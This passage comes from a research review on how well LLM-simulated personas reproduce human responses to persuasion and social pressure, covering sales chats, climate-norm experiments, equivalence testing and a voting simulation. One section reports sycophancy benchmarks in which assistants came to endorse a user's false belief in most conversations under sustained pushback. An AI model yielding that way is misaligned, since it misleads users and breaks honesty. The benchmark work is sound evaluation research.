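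That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would probably show such a difference. Two parents might have identical profiles and identical conversations so far, but one has the money and is about to write a message at step 3, while the other has just lost his job and will write one at step 1. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes them, so a perfect simulator would produce each message half the time. Its average of 2 would be one step too willing for the parent who doesn't buy and one step too reluctant for the parent who does, even though it described the pair correctly.

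The simulator with the extra instruction shows this pattern, with almost no error overall and errors in opposite directions for the two groups. Some of the remaining difference may well be a real failure to pick up signs of fading interest, but Chen's comparison can't separate that from the effect of information that only the parent had. Testing how well people or models can predict the eventual buyers from the same conversations could distinguish the two.

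Missing information can explain why the original simulator confused buyers with non-buyers, but not why it overstated average willingness to buy across the two groups combined.

### Responses to a sales pitch

Chen also sorted 595 of the stopping points by what the sales agent had just done. After a pitch, 45.3% of real parents were considering the purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the shares were 3.5% and 4.7%. Compared with a question, a pitch appeared to raise consideration by 42 points in real parents and 71 points in simulated ones. This is the clearest case in either study of a simulator overstating how well pressure works. The real agent chose when to pitch, perhaps when parents already seemed interested, so neither difference is the true effect of a pitch. But the real and simulated parents were responding to the same conversations, so the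 agent's timing can't explain why so many more of the simulated ones were considering the purchase after a pitch.

When the agent pushed to close the sale, 18.9% of real parents resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, 10.6% of real parents and 2.4% of simulated ones resisted. The shortfall is 8.2 points in both situations, although Chen says the missing resistance is concentrated after pressure tactics. The simulated parents refused too rarely, but pressure raised their refusals about as much as it did for real parents. Their interest responded too strongly, and an agent trained on them would learn to pitch more than it should.

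### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Luna may have objected too much because a simulator needs only knowledge of physics to object to a claim about black holes, and it has more than enough. Writing "Busy" requires it to stop contributing to the conversation, which assistants have little training in, and this may be why the simulated parents refused too little. This is the most plausible explanation, but it is tentative because the two studies differ in language, models and prompts.

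A simulated user can also be both knowledgeable and eager to talk, disputing the facts but continuing the conversation for as long as the assistant does. Researchers would call this user stubborn if they measured only its objections and compliant if they measured only its willingness to stay.

Simulators also differ from one another. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had eight models play people who had posted an opinion on a Reddit forum and invited others to change their minds. Each model read one reply at a time and judged whether it had succeeded. The real posters had marked half of the 6,032 replies as having persuaded them.

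The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded the poster and 75% of those that hadn't. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%. Gemini was much easier to persuade than GLM, but both models distinguished only weakly between arguments that had worked on people and arguments that hadn't. The human benchmark is also imperfect, because posters who change their minds may not want to say so publicly.

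### Sycophancy tests that use a simulated user

Sycophancy tests increasingly use a model to play the user who pushes back against the assistant's correct answers. Huang warns that a GPT simulator may apply pressure mainly when the assistant is wrong, so that the test measures fact-checking rather than whether the assistant can hold a position the user dislikes.

The warning applies most to simulators that can decide when to object. If an assistant endorsed 100 false beliefs, then at the rates in Huang's data, Luna would object 58 times and people about 12 times. A developer who relied on Luna would wrongly expect users to object to most of these endorsements.

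Some tests avoid the problem by telling the simulator what to do. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who held a false belief and was not allowed to concede, for up to 25 turns. The assistant, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had endorsed the belief in 50% of conversations by turn 5 and 92% by turn 25. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, the figures were 46% and 75%. With a fixed script of four follow-up messages, the assistant had endorsed the belief in only 20% of conversations by turn 5. The result therefore depends partly on how well the simulated user argues.

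Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, found less dependence on the simulator. Their simulated user sends five messages and follows a written plan for each, adapting it to the assistant's replies. Swapping among three simulators changed each assistant's sycophancy rate by at most 8 points, which could be due to chance. This is consistent with *SPINE*, where the choice of model also made little difference in the first five turns. A detailed plan probably also reduces this dependence, because it leaves the simulator fewer decisions.

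Another option is to replace the simulator with prewritten messages. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent the same messages to 60 models regardless of their answers, so that every model faced the same pressure. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) also uses prewritten messages and changes only the words that introduce each push, such as an appeal to authority. However, a scripted user can't respond to what the assistant says, and the results depend heavily on the script's wording. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), replacing the standard script with 12 alternatives lowered the rate at which three small models abandoned correct answers by 13 to 29 points on average.

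None of these designs shows how often an assistant would back down in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often users pressure it. When the assistant in Huang's sample correctly challenged a claim, about four in five of the users who replied never visibly objected. A user who insists for 25 turns is a useful stress test, but few real users are likely to be that persistent.

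## Two social-norm experiments on climate re-run with personas

Telling people what most others think is a mild form of social pressure, since nobody argues with them or watches what they do next. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) asked whether personas overstate the effect of such messages. It re-ran two published experiments on climate change with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of the respondents. The main tests were registered before the researchers saw any of the model's answers.

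Sonnet's personas did not clearly overstate how much the messages changed people's intentions, and they greatly understated how much one message changed people's beliefs about each other. The result for intentions is weaker than it sounds, because a model whose answers did not change in response to the messages would have passed the same test.

### The human experiments

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, surveyed about 6,000 American adults in April 2021. Respondents first guessed how many out of 100 Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. They guessed 62 on average, but in an earlier wave of the survey 79% had said yes. A randomly chosen third then learned the real figure, another third learned nothing, and the rest saw a different statistic. Shao and colleagues used the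 first two groups, 4,003 people, so about half of the people they simulated had seen the real figure.

The main outcome was how much of $450 each respondent gave to a climate charity instead of keeping, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choices of 25 people. The message raised donations by about $16, from an average of $249. It also raised respondents' estimates of how many Americans think people should eat less meat, avoid flights or take four other climate-friendly steps, by 0.35 standard deviations (SD), or about a third of the ordinary spread of answers between people. Respondents' willingness to engage in activism, such as attending a rally or writing to officials, rose by only 0.012 SD, which could easily be chance.

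Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, ran a similar experiment in 11 countries, including Brazil, India, Germany and Japan. They tested the message on 3,361 people who believed that humans cause climate change at least in part. Everyone saw a reminder of their own guess about how common this belief is in their country. About half also saw the real survey figure for their country, which ranged from 71% in Indonesia to 88% in Brazil.

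Those who saw the real figure were slightly more willing to express their opinion on climate change to fellow citizens they didn't know (0.05 SD, 90% interval −0.02 to 0.11). None of the five other outcomes, such as willingness to change one's lifestyle, clearly changed. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, the message raised estimates of the consensus by 10.8 percentage points, so people seem to have taken in the figure.

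In both experiments, respondents answered alone and online, and no friend or neighbour would learn their answers. The messages could still work through informational influence or respondents' wish to see themselves as decent citizens, but they lacked the threat of exposure that made the Michigan voting letters so effective.

### How a respondent became a persona

Shao and colleagues built a persona for each respondent from everything they had read and answered before the message, including their own guess about other people's views. Sonnet then answered as each persona in separate sessions, some with the message and some without. For the main outcomes, the researchers averaged two answers per condition. They collected 50,906 answers in all.

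Each real respondent is in only one group, so the people who read the message differ by chance from those who didn't. The same persona can be put in both groups, which removes most of this noise. In the American experiment, the 95% interval for the message's effect on intentions extends about 0.005 SD either side of the estimate for Sonnet's personas and about 0.055 SD for people. Nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes from the human data, so running more personas would hardly reduce it.

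Using the same detailed persona twice also prevents the model from playing a different kind of person depending on the message. A model given few details about the person may do this, and the researcher would then mistake the change of character for an effect of the message.

### Intentions and beliefs

For the American experiment, Shao and colleagues chose three questions about intentions to express one's views publicly as the main outcome, instead of the donation. For the 11-country experiment, they used the intention to discuss climate change. They also examined the American respondents' beliefs about which climate-friendly steps others endorse.

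| Effect of the message (SD) | People | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to speak out, United States | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Intention to discuss climate change, 11 countries | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Beliefs about what others endorse, United States | 0.351 | 0.065 |

In the United States, the effect on intentions was four times as large for Sonnet as for people, but the ratio means little because the human effect is close to zero. The differences between Sonnet and people were 0.021 and 0.009 SD. Their 95% intervals rule out overstatement of more than 0.08 SD, which is small in absolute terms. But they don't rule out an overstatement of 0.06 SD, which would make Sonnet's effect three times the human one in the 11 countries.

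Two of the four registered tests checked whether the average effect on intentions was larger in personas. The other two checked whether the effect depended more, in personas, on how much someone had underestimated support beforehand. One unit of underestimation is one standard deviation of the guesses, which was about 21 points for Americans, so a respondent who guessed 58 instead of 79 was one unit too low. The effect should grow with each unit, because the message gives more new information to people who underestimated support by more.

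None of the four tests found statistically significant overstatement, but one came very close. In the 11 countries, the message's effect on personas' intentions grew by 0.032 SD for each unit of underestimation. Among people, the effect shrank by 0.036 SD per unit, which could be due to chance. The p-value for this difference, the probability of a gap at least this large if personas and people reacted alike, was 0.013. Because running four tests raises the risk of a false positive, Shao and colleagues applied a standard correction that roughly multiplies the smallest p-value by four. The corrected value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

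### Testing for agreement

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two things are the same. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that there may be no meaningful difference, or there may be one that the study missed because it was too small or its data too variable.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends equivalence testing for this situation. The method requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Two tests then check whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. The simulation passes if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

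Shao and colleagues set the margin at 0.10 SD. For intentions in the American experiment, the difference was 0.021 with a standard error of about 0.028, so the interval is

0.021 ± 1.645 × 0.028,

or from −0.025 to 0.067. This lies well inside the margin, and Sonnet passed. It also passed on the average effect in the 11 countries and on how the American effect varied with prior underestimation. It failed only on the corresponding comparison for the 11 countries, where the interval reached −0.118. A developer could present three passes out of four as evidence that the personas respond to social norms much as people do.

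### The zero-reference check

Shao and colleagues' zero-reference check shows why that conclusion would be wrong. It asks how a model that ignored the message completely would have scored. For intentions in the American experiment, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The model gives the same answer with and without the message, so its effect is exactly 0 and has no uncertainty.
2. People's effect was 0.007, so the model's error is −0.007. The only uncertainty is in the human estimate, which has a standard error of 0.028.
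3. The far end of the 90% interval for the error lies 0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053 from zero.
4. Since 0.053 is less than the margin of 0.10, the model passes.

The corresponding figures for the other three comparisons are 0.061, 0.080 and 0.085. A model that ignored the message would therefore have passed all four tests, while Sonnet passed three. The human results were already public, so the researchers could have worked this out before running any personas.

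The problem occurred with two of the other models they tested, Qwen and Gemma. In the American experiment, the message lowered the intentions of the personas these models played, by 0.017 SD for Qwen and 0.019 SD for Gemma. Both models still passed and received the label "calibrated" under the rules that Shao and colleagues had registered.

The passes are uninformative because people's intentions barely changed, so a model that predicted no effect from the message would be nearly right. In the American experiment, it would have been closer to the human estimate than Sonnet was. In the 11 countries, Sonnet was closer, with an error of 0.009 compared with 0.031. With a margin of 0.07, Sonnet would have passed there and the no-effect model would have failed. But researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterward they could pick one that favors the model they are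 testing.

The check also helps researchers judge how serious an overstatement is. A simulator that doubles the human effect has as large an error as one that shows no effect. If the true human effect is 0.05 SD and a simulator shows 0.10 SD, a researcher who assumed that the message does nothing would be just as accurate.

An outcome on which people responded more would make a better test. One candidate is donations, which rose by $16. If their standard deviation is about $147, as in the survey's first wave, the increase is roughly 0.11 SD, with a standard error of 0.03. The zero-reference figure is then about 0.16, so a simulator that ignored the message would fail at a margin of 0.10, while one that matched the human effect would pass.

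Even on such an outcome, an unresponsive simulator can pass by luck. Shao and colleagues give an example with a human effect of 0.118 SD, a standard error of 0.05 and a margin of 0.20. A simulator that ignored the message would narrowly fail, because 0.118 + 1.645 × 0.05 is slightly more than 0.20. But simulated answers vary a little at random, and a shift of only 0.002 SD in the right direction would let it pass. At the precision assumed in the example, this would happen 43% of the time. Reducing the margin to 0.185 would cut the risk to 5%.

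Passing an equivalence test therefore isn't evidence that a model responds to the treatment unless the researcher also reports how a model that doesn't respond would have done. Shao and colleagues recommend publishing that figure beside every equivalence test result. When they applied the check to 70 other survey experiments, they found many uninformative passes.

Sonnet did respond to the messages, but the evidence for this comes from its own answers, not from the equivalence tests. In those answers, the 95% intervals for the messages' effects on intentions run from 0.023 to 0.032 SD in the United States and from 0.032 to 0.048 SD in the 11 countries. Both intervals exclude zero, but the effects are very small.

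### Beliefs changed too little

The American respondents' beliefs provide a harder test because people changed them substantially. A model that ignored the message would miss the human change by about 0.40 SD (the zero-reference figure) and fail by a wide margin. Sonnet also failed, because its personas' beliefs moved by only 0.065 SD, less than a fifth of the human change. For all five models that answered these questions, the personas' beliefs changed less than people's did, with effects from −0.075 to 0.197 SD.

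Yet the message's effect depended on earlier mistakes about as much in Sonnet's personas as in people. For each unit by which someone had underestimated support, the message raised their later estimates by an extra 0.182 SD among people and 0.162 among Sonnet's personas. In the 11 countries, the figures were 0.081 for people and 0.096 for the personas. Shao and colleagues had registered a test of whether this dependence had the right direction. Sonnet passed it in both experiments, which a model that ignored the message could not have done.

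Respondents and personas started from the same guesses, so the two results are consistent only if people's estimates also rose for a reason unrelated to how wrong they had been. American respondents underestimated support by about 0.8 units on average. If the relationship is linear, correcting that error accounts for 0.8 × 0.182, or about 0.15 SD, of the human change and leaves 0.20 SD that doesn't depend on the earlier guess. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives 0.13 SD and leaves −0.07. The personas corrected their mistakes about as much as people did but lacked the general upward shift.

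One possible reason is that the message gave the share of Americans who think people should try to fight global warming, while the questions asked how many think people should avoid flights or eat less meat. People apparently took the first as a sign of the second, but Sonnet may have treated them as separate facts. That is logically defensible, but it imitates people poorly. The personas' earlier answers, which were in the prompt, may also have kept their later answers from changing. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

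The direction test also has a weakness, because a model can pass it with a very weak response. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral all passed in the American experiment, although the dependence on earlier guesses was only 0.032 to 0.045 SD per unit, at most about a quarter of the human figure. GLM failed in that experiment, and OLMo failed in the 11-country one.

### From belief to intention

The American respondents' beliefs about others changed a lot, but their intentions to speak out barely changed. Shao and colleagues note that earlier research on correcting misperceived norms has found the same pattern.

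Sonnet's personas showed a much smaller gap between changes in beliefs and changes in intentions than people did. Their intentions moved 0.43 SD for every SD their beliefs moved (0.028 ÷ 0.065), compared with 0.02 SD for people (0.007 ÷ 0.351). Even if the effect on people's intentions were at the top of its 95% interval, their ratio would be only about 0.18.

This comparison is rough, and Shao and colleagues do not make it. The message may also change intentions without first changing these particular beliefs. But the comparison suggests that personas could understate how much the message changes beliefs and overstate how much those beliefs change intentions. The two errors would then offset each other, and the average effect on intentions would look about right. If a researcher fixed only the first error, for instance by making the message more forceful until personas' beliefs moved as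 much as people's, the personas' intentions might change far too much.

### Whether Sonnet knew the experiment

Sonnet recognised the American experiment in all 20 attempts, so it might have answered from memory, as gpt-oss-120B may have done when Bose's prompt named the Asch experiment. Shao and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet would reproduce the published 79% without a persona, and it never did.

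Memory of the paper is a poor explanation for the results. Andre and colleagues' main finding is that correcting misperceptions makes people more willing to act, and they report a belief change of about a third of a standard deviation. A model reproducing the paper from memory would have shown a large change in beliefs and probably a noticeable one in intentions, but Sonnet showed neither. Its results could in principle reflect the paper's finding that activism barely changed, but only if it had retained that minor result without the main ones.

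### Which results the researchers planned

Shao and colleagues set the four tests for overstatement, the 0.10 SD margin and the direction test before they saw any of the model's answers. They added the zero-reference check afterwards, but the timing matters little for that check because it uses only the published human results, so its result would have been the same either way.

The finding on average belief change deserves more caution. The researchers had registered it as one of eight additional outcomes that they would only describe, and they chose to emphasise it and apply the 0.10 margin to it after seeing the results. Even allowing for that selection, noise can't plausibly explain the difference between Sonnet and people, which is 0.287 SD (90% interval 0.237 to 0.337), more than nine standard errors from zero. But because the outcome was selected for being striking, the size of this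 gap may not be typical of the other outcomes.

### Intentions are also self-reports

Sonnet's small effects on intentions match what people said they would do. Neither experiment recorded whether anyone later spoke up about the climate, so we can't tell whether the personas' responses match how people behave.

As with reported voting, misreporting could have made the human effects look too large or too small. Respondents who read the message could tell which answer looks good, so some may have exaggerated their intentions. Others may have held their answers steady because they dislike being swayed by a statistic. Andre and colleagues tried to reduce exaggeration by promising anonymity. They also presented the figure as feedback on a guess that could earn respondents a dollar, so that it looked less like an attempt at persuasion.

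The donations are a partial check on the stated intentions because they involved real money. They rose by roughly 0.11 SD, while stated willingness to engage in activism hardly changed. If donating and activism reflect the same underlying response, the stated intentions understate it, and so does a persona that reproduces them.

But respondents' stated support for climate policies also rose, by 0.07 SD, so they weren't concealing their response in all their answers. Andre and colleagues suggest that activism demands more of people and is harder to change. They also cite research in which people sometimes do less once they learn that others are already on their side. If either explanation is right, the respondents answered truthfully and Sonnet's near-zero effect is accurate.

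## Effect sizes across larger collections of experiments

In Chen's matchmaking conversations, a sales pitch appeared to move simulated parents about 1.7 times as much as real ones (71 points against 42). This could mean that simulators are oversensitive to pressure, or that they exaggerate the effect of anything in a prompt, including plain facts. To tell which, we need to know how much simulators exaggerate in general and whether they exaggerate social influence more.

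### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence on the general tendency comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how such samples would answer under each experimental condition, and took the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect.

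GPT-4 was good at predicting which treatments would have larger effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain that result.

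However, a correlation does not show whether the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect even though each prediction is ten times too large. Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large.

Shao and colleagues reanalysed the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. They scored GPT-4 by

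skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model ÷ mean squared error of always predicting zero).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts no effect scores 0. GPT-4 scored 0.10, even though its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.81. When Shao and colleagues multiplied its predictions by a common factor, which they estimated for each experiment from all the others, the score rose to 0.66.

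The two scores imply roughly how large the exaggeration was. If every prediction is multiplied by *s*, skill follows a parabola that starts at zero when *s* is 0 and peaks at the best factor, *s\**:

skill = 0.66 × [1 − (1 − *s*/*s\**)²].

The unadjusted predictions have *s* = 1 and a skill of 0.10, which gives an *s\** of about 0.52. GPT-4's predicted effects were therefore about twice as large as they should have been. The correction is simple, but it requires human results from similar experiments, which a researcher simulating a new kind of pressure doesn't have.

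### What a prediction of no effect would have scored

Shao and colleagues also applied their zero-reference check to the archive to measure how often a model whose answers never changed in response to a treatment would have matched people. They counted a match when the data ruled out an error larger than 0.20 SD.

| Number of comparisons | Prediction of zero matches | Prediction of zero fails |
|---|---|---|
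| GPT-4 matches | 42 | 16 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 |

GPT-4 matched people on 58 comparisons, while always predicting zero matched them on 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. Shao and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4 correctly predicted whether a human effect would be statistically significant. GPT-4 was right on 91 or 110 comparisons, depending on how its own uncertainty is calculated. Always answering "not significant" would have been right on 93.

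The 16 matches in the top right are better evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments. A simulator with no response, but with the same random variation in its answers, would have averaged only 1.58 such matches. After the rescaling, GPT-4 matched people on 76 comparisons, including 22 where a prediction of zero did not match. So GPT-4 had learned something about which treatments work, but the exaggeration hid much of it. Shao and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results of their own climate experiments and label it exploratory.

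Both analyses pool experiments across all topics. They show that GPT-4 exaggerated effect sizes by a factor of about two overall, but not whether it exaggerated the effects of social pressure by more or less than that.

### How general the exaggeration is

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports much larger factors from re-running five social science experiments with simulated participants. Simulations given only a participant's demographics overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this to 4.9. For most types of simulation, the correlation with the human effects was above 0.9, but five experiments are too few to show much about other experiments.

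Some of the difference may come from how the two analyses measure effects. The five-experiment study used Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them. Suppose a message raises support by 2 points among both people and personas. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and the personas' only 5, *d* is 0.10 for people and 0.40 for the personas. The personas seem four times as responsive even though the message moved both groups equally. Simulated answers are often too uniform, so this could account for part of the larger factors. It can't account for the factor of two in the 70-experiment archive, because Shao and colleagues divided both human and simulated effects by the human spread.

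Other collections support the view that simulators predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *The AI interviewer* summarises Cui and colleagues' replication of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and distorted the effect sizes. An interaction occurs when an effect differs between circumstances or kinds of people, as when a message sways the young more than the old. Anthis and colleagues note that the 2024 version of the archive study found low correlations for demographic interactions and for field experiments, which take place outside a survey.

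Simulators sometimes understate an effect or reverse it. In a second study, Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which groups of five had to pool facts that only some members knew. In human groups, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts that came up by 2.9 out of 30. It added only 1.0 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 played all five members and 1.4 when a Qwen model did. With a Mistral model, it reduced the number by 1.8.

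Sonnet's simulated groups mentioned an average of 27.2 facts even without a facilitator, so the facilitator could have added at most 2.8. Similarly, pressure can add little when a simulator already signs nearly every petition.

### Eleven messages about climate change

Testing whether simulations exaggerate social influence more than other kinds of influence requires an experiment that includes both. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses human data from an experiment that comes close. An international team had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to read one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. The team recorded belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured as the number of trees, up to eight, that each participant earned through a task.

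Li and Ji gave each participant's background to three small models (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). The profile covered age, education, politics, household appliances and the participant's estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree that climate change is human-caused. Each model then answered as that person. If the participant had seen a message, the prompt included it.

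The models' treatment effects were off by an average of 8.8 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.2 and 4.3 points for two simple regression methods. The regressions had an advantage, because Li and Ji fitted them to the answers of people who had read each message, whereas the models had to forecast the response. But much of the regressions' error may come from chance variation in the human data, because Li and Ji calculated effects country by country, with about 80 people per group. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect forecast would miss the measured effect by about 3 points on average.

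Li and Ji also report the direction of GPT-4o-mini's error for each type of message. Positive numbers mean that the model overstated the effect.

| Type of message | Belief | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations, such as writing a letter to future generations | +10.05 | +6.24 |
| Reasons and facts, such as the scientific consensus | +8.09 | +5.52 |
| Cultural and group norms | +3.34 | +3.83 |

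Messages about norms had the smallest errors, with almost no error on tree planting (+0.64). This fits poorly with the idea that simulators are especially sensitive to social influence. Li and Ji suggest that norms are easier to simulate because text states them explicitly, whereas imagining one's future self draws on experience that text leaves out.

However, the categories do not cleanly separate social influence from other kinds. Only two of the four messages in the norms group concern what other people do: the "dynamic norm", which describes a growing trend, and an appeal to work together. The other two appeal to moral values and to people's attachment to their society. A message that corrects misperceptions of how many others share one's views, much like the one Andre and colleagues tested, is in the second group, where the errors are more than twice as large for belief.

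A smaller error in points can also be a larger exaggeration relative to the real effect. If a norm message moves people by 1 point and the model by 4, while a factual message moves people by 8 points and the model by 16, the error is smaller for the norm message (3 points versus 8), but the model exaggerates that message's effect fourfold and the factual message's effect twofold. So the table shows that GPT-4o-mini's errors were smaller for norm messages, but not that it exaggerated their effects by a smaller factor.

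### Reversing the message

Li and Ji then edited the dynamic-norm message to find out what GPT-4o-mini was responding to. The original says that more people than ever are changing their lifestyles and supporting climate policies. One edited version says only that people's lifestyles and views vary. Another says that fewer people are doing these things than before and that support for climate policies has declined. The edits left the lists of practices and policies unchanged.

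Removing the trend reduced the error in the message's effect by 2.3 points for belief and 1.8 for policy support. Reversing the trend reduced the error by 2.4 and 2.2 points, respectively. GPT-4o-mini was therefore responding to the claim about other people, not just to the subject of climate change. Because the error can't have fallen by more than its original size, the model must have overstated the dynamic norm's effect on belief by at least 2.4 points.

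No human participants read the edited versions, and Li and Ji still measured error as the distance from the human effect of the original message. The drop in error therefore doesn't show whether the reversed message turned personas against climate action or had no effect on them.

Responsiveness to content also extended beyond norms. Removing the persuasive content from the scientific consensus message reduced its error by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support, about twice as much as for the dynamic norm. For the future-self message, the reductions were 1.2 and 0.3.

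### Beliefs and actions

People's climate beliefs correlated only weakly (0.11) with the number of trees they earned. Among GPT-4o-mini's personas, the correlation was 0.39. Human misreporting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the number of trees measures what people did. But people may have overstated their beliefs, and the task also measures patience with tedious work, which a persona doesn't need.

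A persona that acts on its stated beliefs will make messages look more useful than they are. If a message changes the persona's beliefs, its actions will tend to change too, whereas a real person may agree with the message and still not do the task. Shao and colleagues' American results hint at a similar link between beliefs and intentions in Sonnet's personas.

When a prompt made GPT-4o-mini first infer a person's values and sense of obligation, the correlation rose to 0.75. The same prompt cut the error in treatment effects from 12.5 to 3.9 points for belief and from 6.5 to 3.5 for policy support, but didn't reduce it for action.

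Another prompt showed the models real answers from six similar people in the same country and condition. This improved their ranking of countries but raised Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting effects on action from 8.4 to 44.2 points, and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. A developer who chose this prompt because it made the personas' ordinary answers look more realistic would have predicted those effects much less accurately.

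As in the petition example, reproducing people's answers accurately did not reliably mean predicting their sensitivity accurately. Across countries, the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's errors in reproducing answers and its errors in predicting the messages' effects was 0.22 for belief, 0.12 for policy support and −0.08 for action.

Li and Ji repeated the main analysis on two other climate experiments, one in 12 countries and one in 27. The models again did worse than the regressions in the 12-country experiment, but did about equally well in the 27-country one. All three models were lightweight versions that developers have since replaced.

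### Facebook's message about friends who had voted

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million American users. Some saw a reminder to vote, while others saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) recreated the experiment with about 20,000 simulated users, using US census data for their demographics and Twitter data for their connections. Three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played the users, and the more capable versions played those with more education.

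In the simulation, every treated user saw the banner "VOTE OR BE SILENCED! One ballot = one voice. Use yours." The social version also showed how many users planned to vote, listed up to six of them whom the treated user followed, and asked "Will you?"

| Effect on turnout (percentage points) | Facebook | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder alone | None detected | 1.2 |
| Social message, direct effect | 0.39 | 3.9 |
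| Social message, including spread between users | | 5.6 |

In the simulation, as on Facebook, the social message about users' peers worked better than the reminder, but its direct effect was ten times as large as on Facebook. Influence between users accounted for too little of the total effect. For each vote the message produced directly, contact between users produced about 4.7 more on Facebook, compared with 0.4 in the simulation.

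Shirani and Bayati attribute the large direct effect to their simulated users seeing the message repeatedly over the 30 rounds before the election, instead of once on the day, and having no distractions. They also point out that other campaigns have raised turnout by 1 to 10 points. A 3.9-point effect is close to the average for social-pressure mailings, so it would be believable for a letter, but not for the message that Facebook showed.

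Repetition probably explains only part of the gap. Even in the early rounds, the social message raised intentions to vote by about 1.5 points, nearly four times Facebook's effect on actual turnout, though people don't always vote when they intend to.

The simulation had no comparable gap between intending to vote and voting. On election day, the prompt repeated the user's latest stated likelihood of voting and asked whether, given that likelihood, the user had voted. Shirani and Bayati treat the close match between intentions and turnout as a sign that intentions are a reliable proxy for turnout, but the prompt practically guaranteed that match. Facebook's 0.39 points came from official voting records.

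### Telling simulated users what is typical

Some simulations put the norm in the instructions. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, built a small copy of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Qwen-8B, a small model from Alibaba, played 558 users, who could read, like, repost or quote each post. In a third of the simulations, the instructions described no norm. In another third, they described liking as typical (about 80% of responses, with 15% reposts and 5% quotes), and in the rest, they described reposting as typical (about 90%, with 10% quotes).

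Without a stated norm, reposts made up less than 2% of users' active responses. When the instructions described reposting as typical, the share rose to between 62% and 83%, depending on how many posts users saw at once. When the instructions described liking as typical, likes made up 93% to 97% of responses, more than the 80% given in the instructions. However, likes were already the most common response without a norm.

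The norm for liking also made users respond more often. Likes rose from 4–10% of all actions to 15–25%, even though the instructions described only which responses were typical, not how often people respond.

Peng and colleagues argue that the norm worked as information about other people, since the simulated users didn't just reproduce the stated percentages. But a description of typical behaviour in a model's standing instructions can easily act as a request to behave that way, whereas a real user who learns that most people repost has received no such request. The study also has no human comparison group, so although the shift from under 2% to over 60% shows that the model is sensitive to the wording, it can't show whether the model is more sensitive than people.

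### Whether social influence is exaggerated more

The Facebook simulation comes closest to isolating social influence, because both groups saw the same banner and only one also read about other users. In the simulation, the social information added 4.4 points to turnout (5.6 − 1.2). On Facebook, where the plain reminder had no detectable effect, it added about 0.4 points. A general doubling of effects can't explain a gap this large. But the simulation's social message also contained the direct question "Will you?", which could have enlarged the effect. So could the repeated exposure and the missing step from intention to vote, neither of which involves peers.

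The climate data suggest the opposite for messages about norms, though smaller errors don't necessarily mean less exaggeration. None of those 11 messages let anyone else learn what a participant did, either, so they test the influence of knowing what others think or do, not the pressure of being watched.

In Chen's study, sales pitches raised simulated parents' interest 1.7 times as much as real parents' interest. That is slightly less than the factor of two by which GPT-4 overstated effects in the 70-experiment archive. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the models and measures differ, but a general tendency to overreact to whatever the prompt contains would be enough to explain Chen's result.

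## What personas report about their personality and how they behave

The simplest way to find out how a simulated user responds to social pressure is to ask it, as the researcher did with the nurse who supported a new tax. This avoids having to script the friends and run the argument. But the answer is useful only if the persona doesn't describe itself too favourably and would behave as it says. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with personality questionnaires and often on models with no persona.

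### One statement at a time, or twenty

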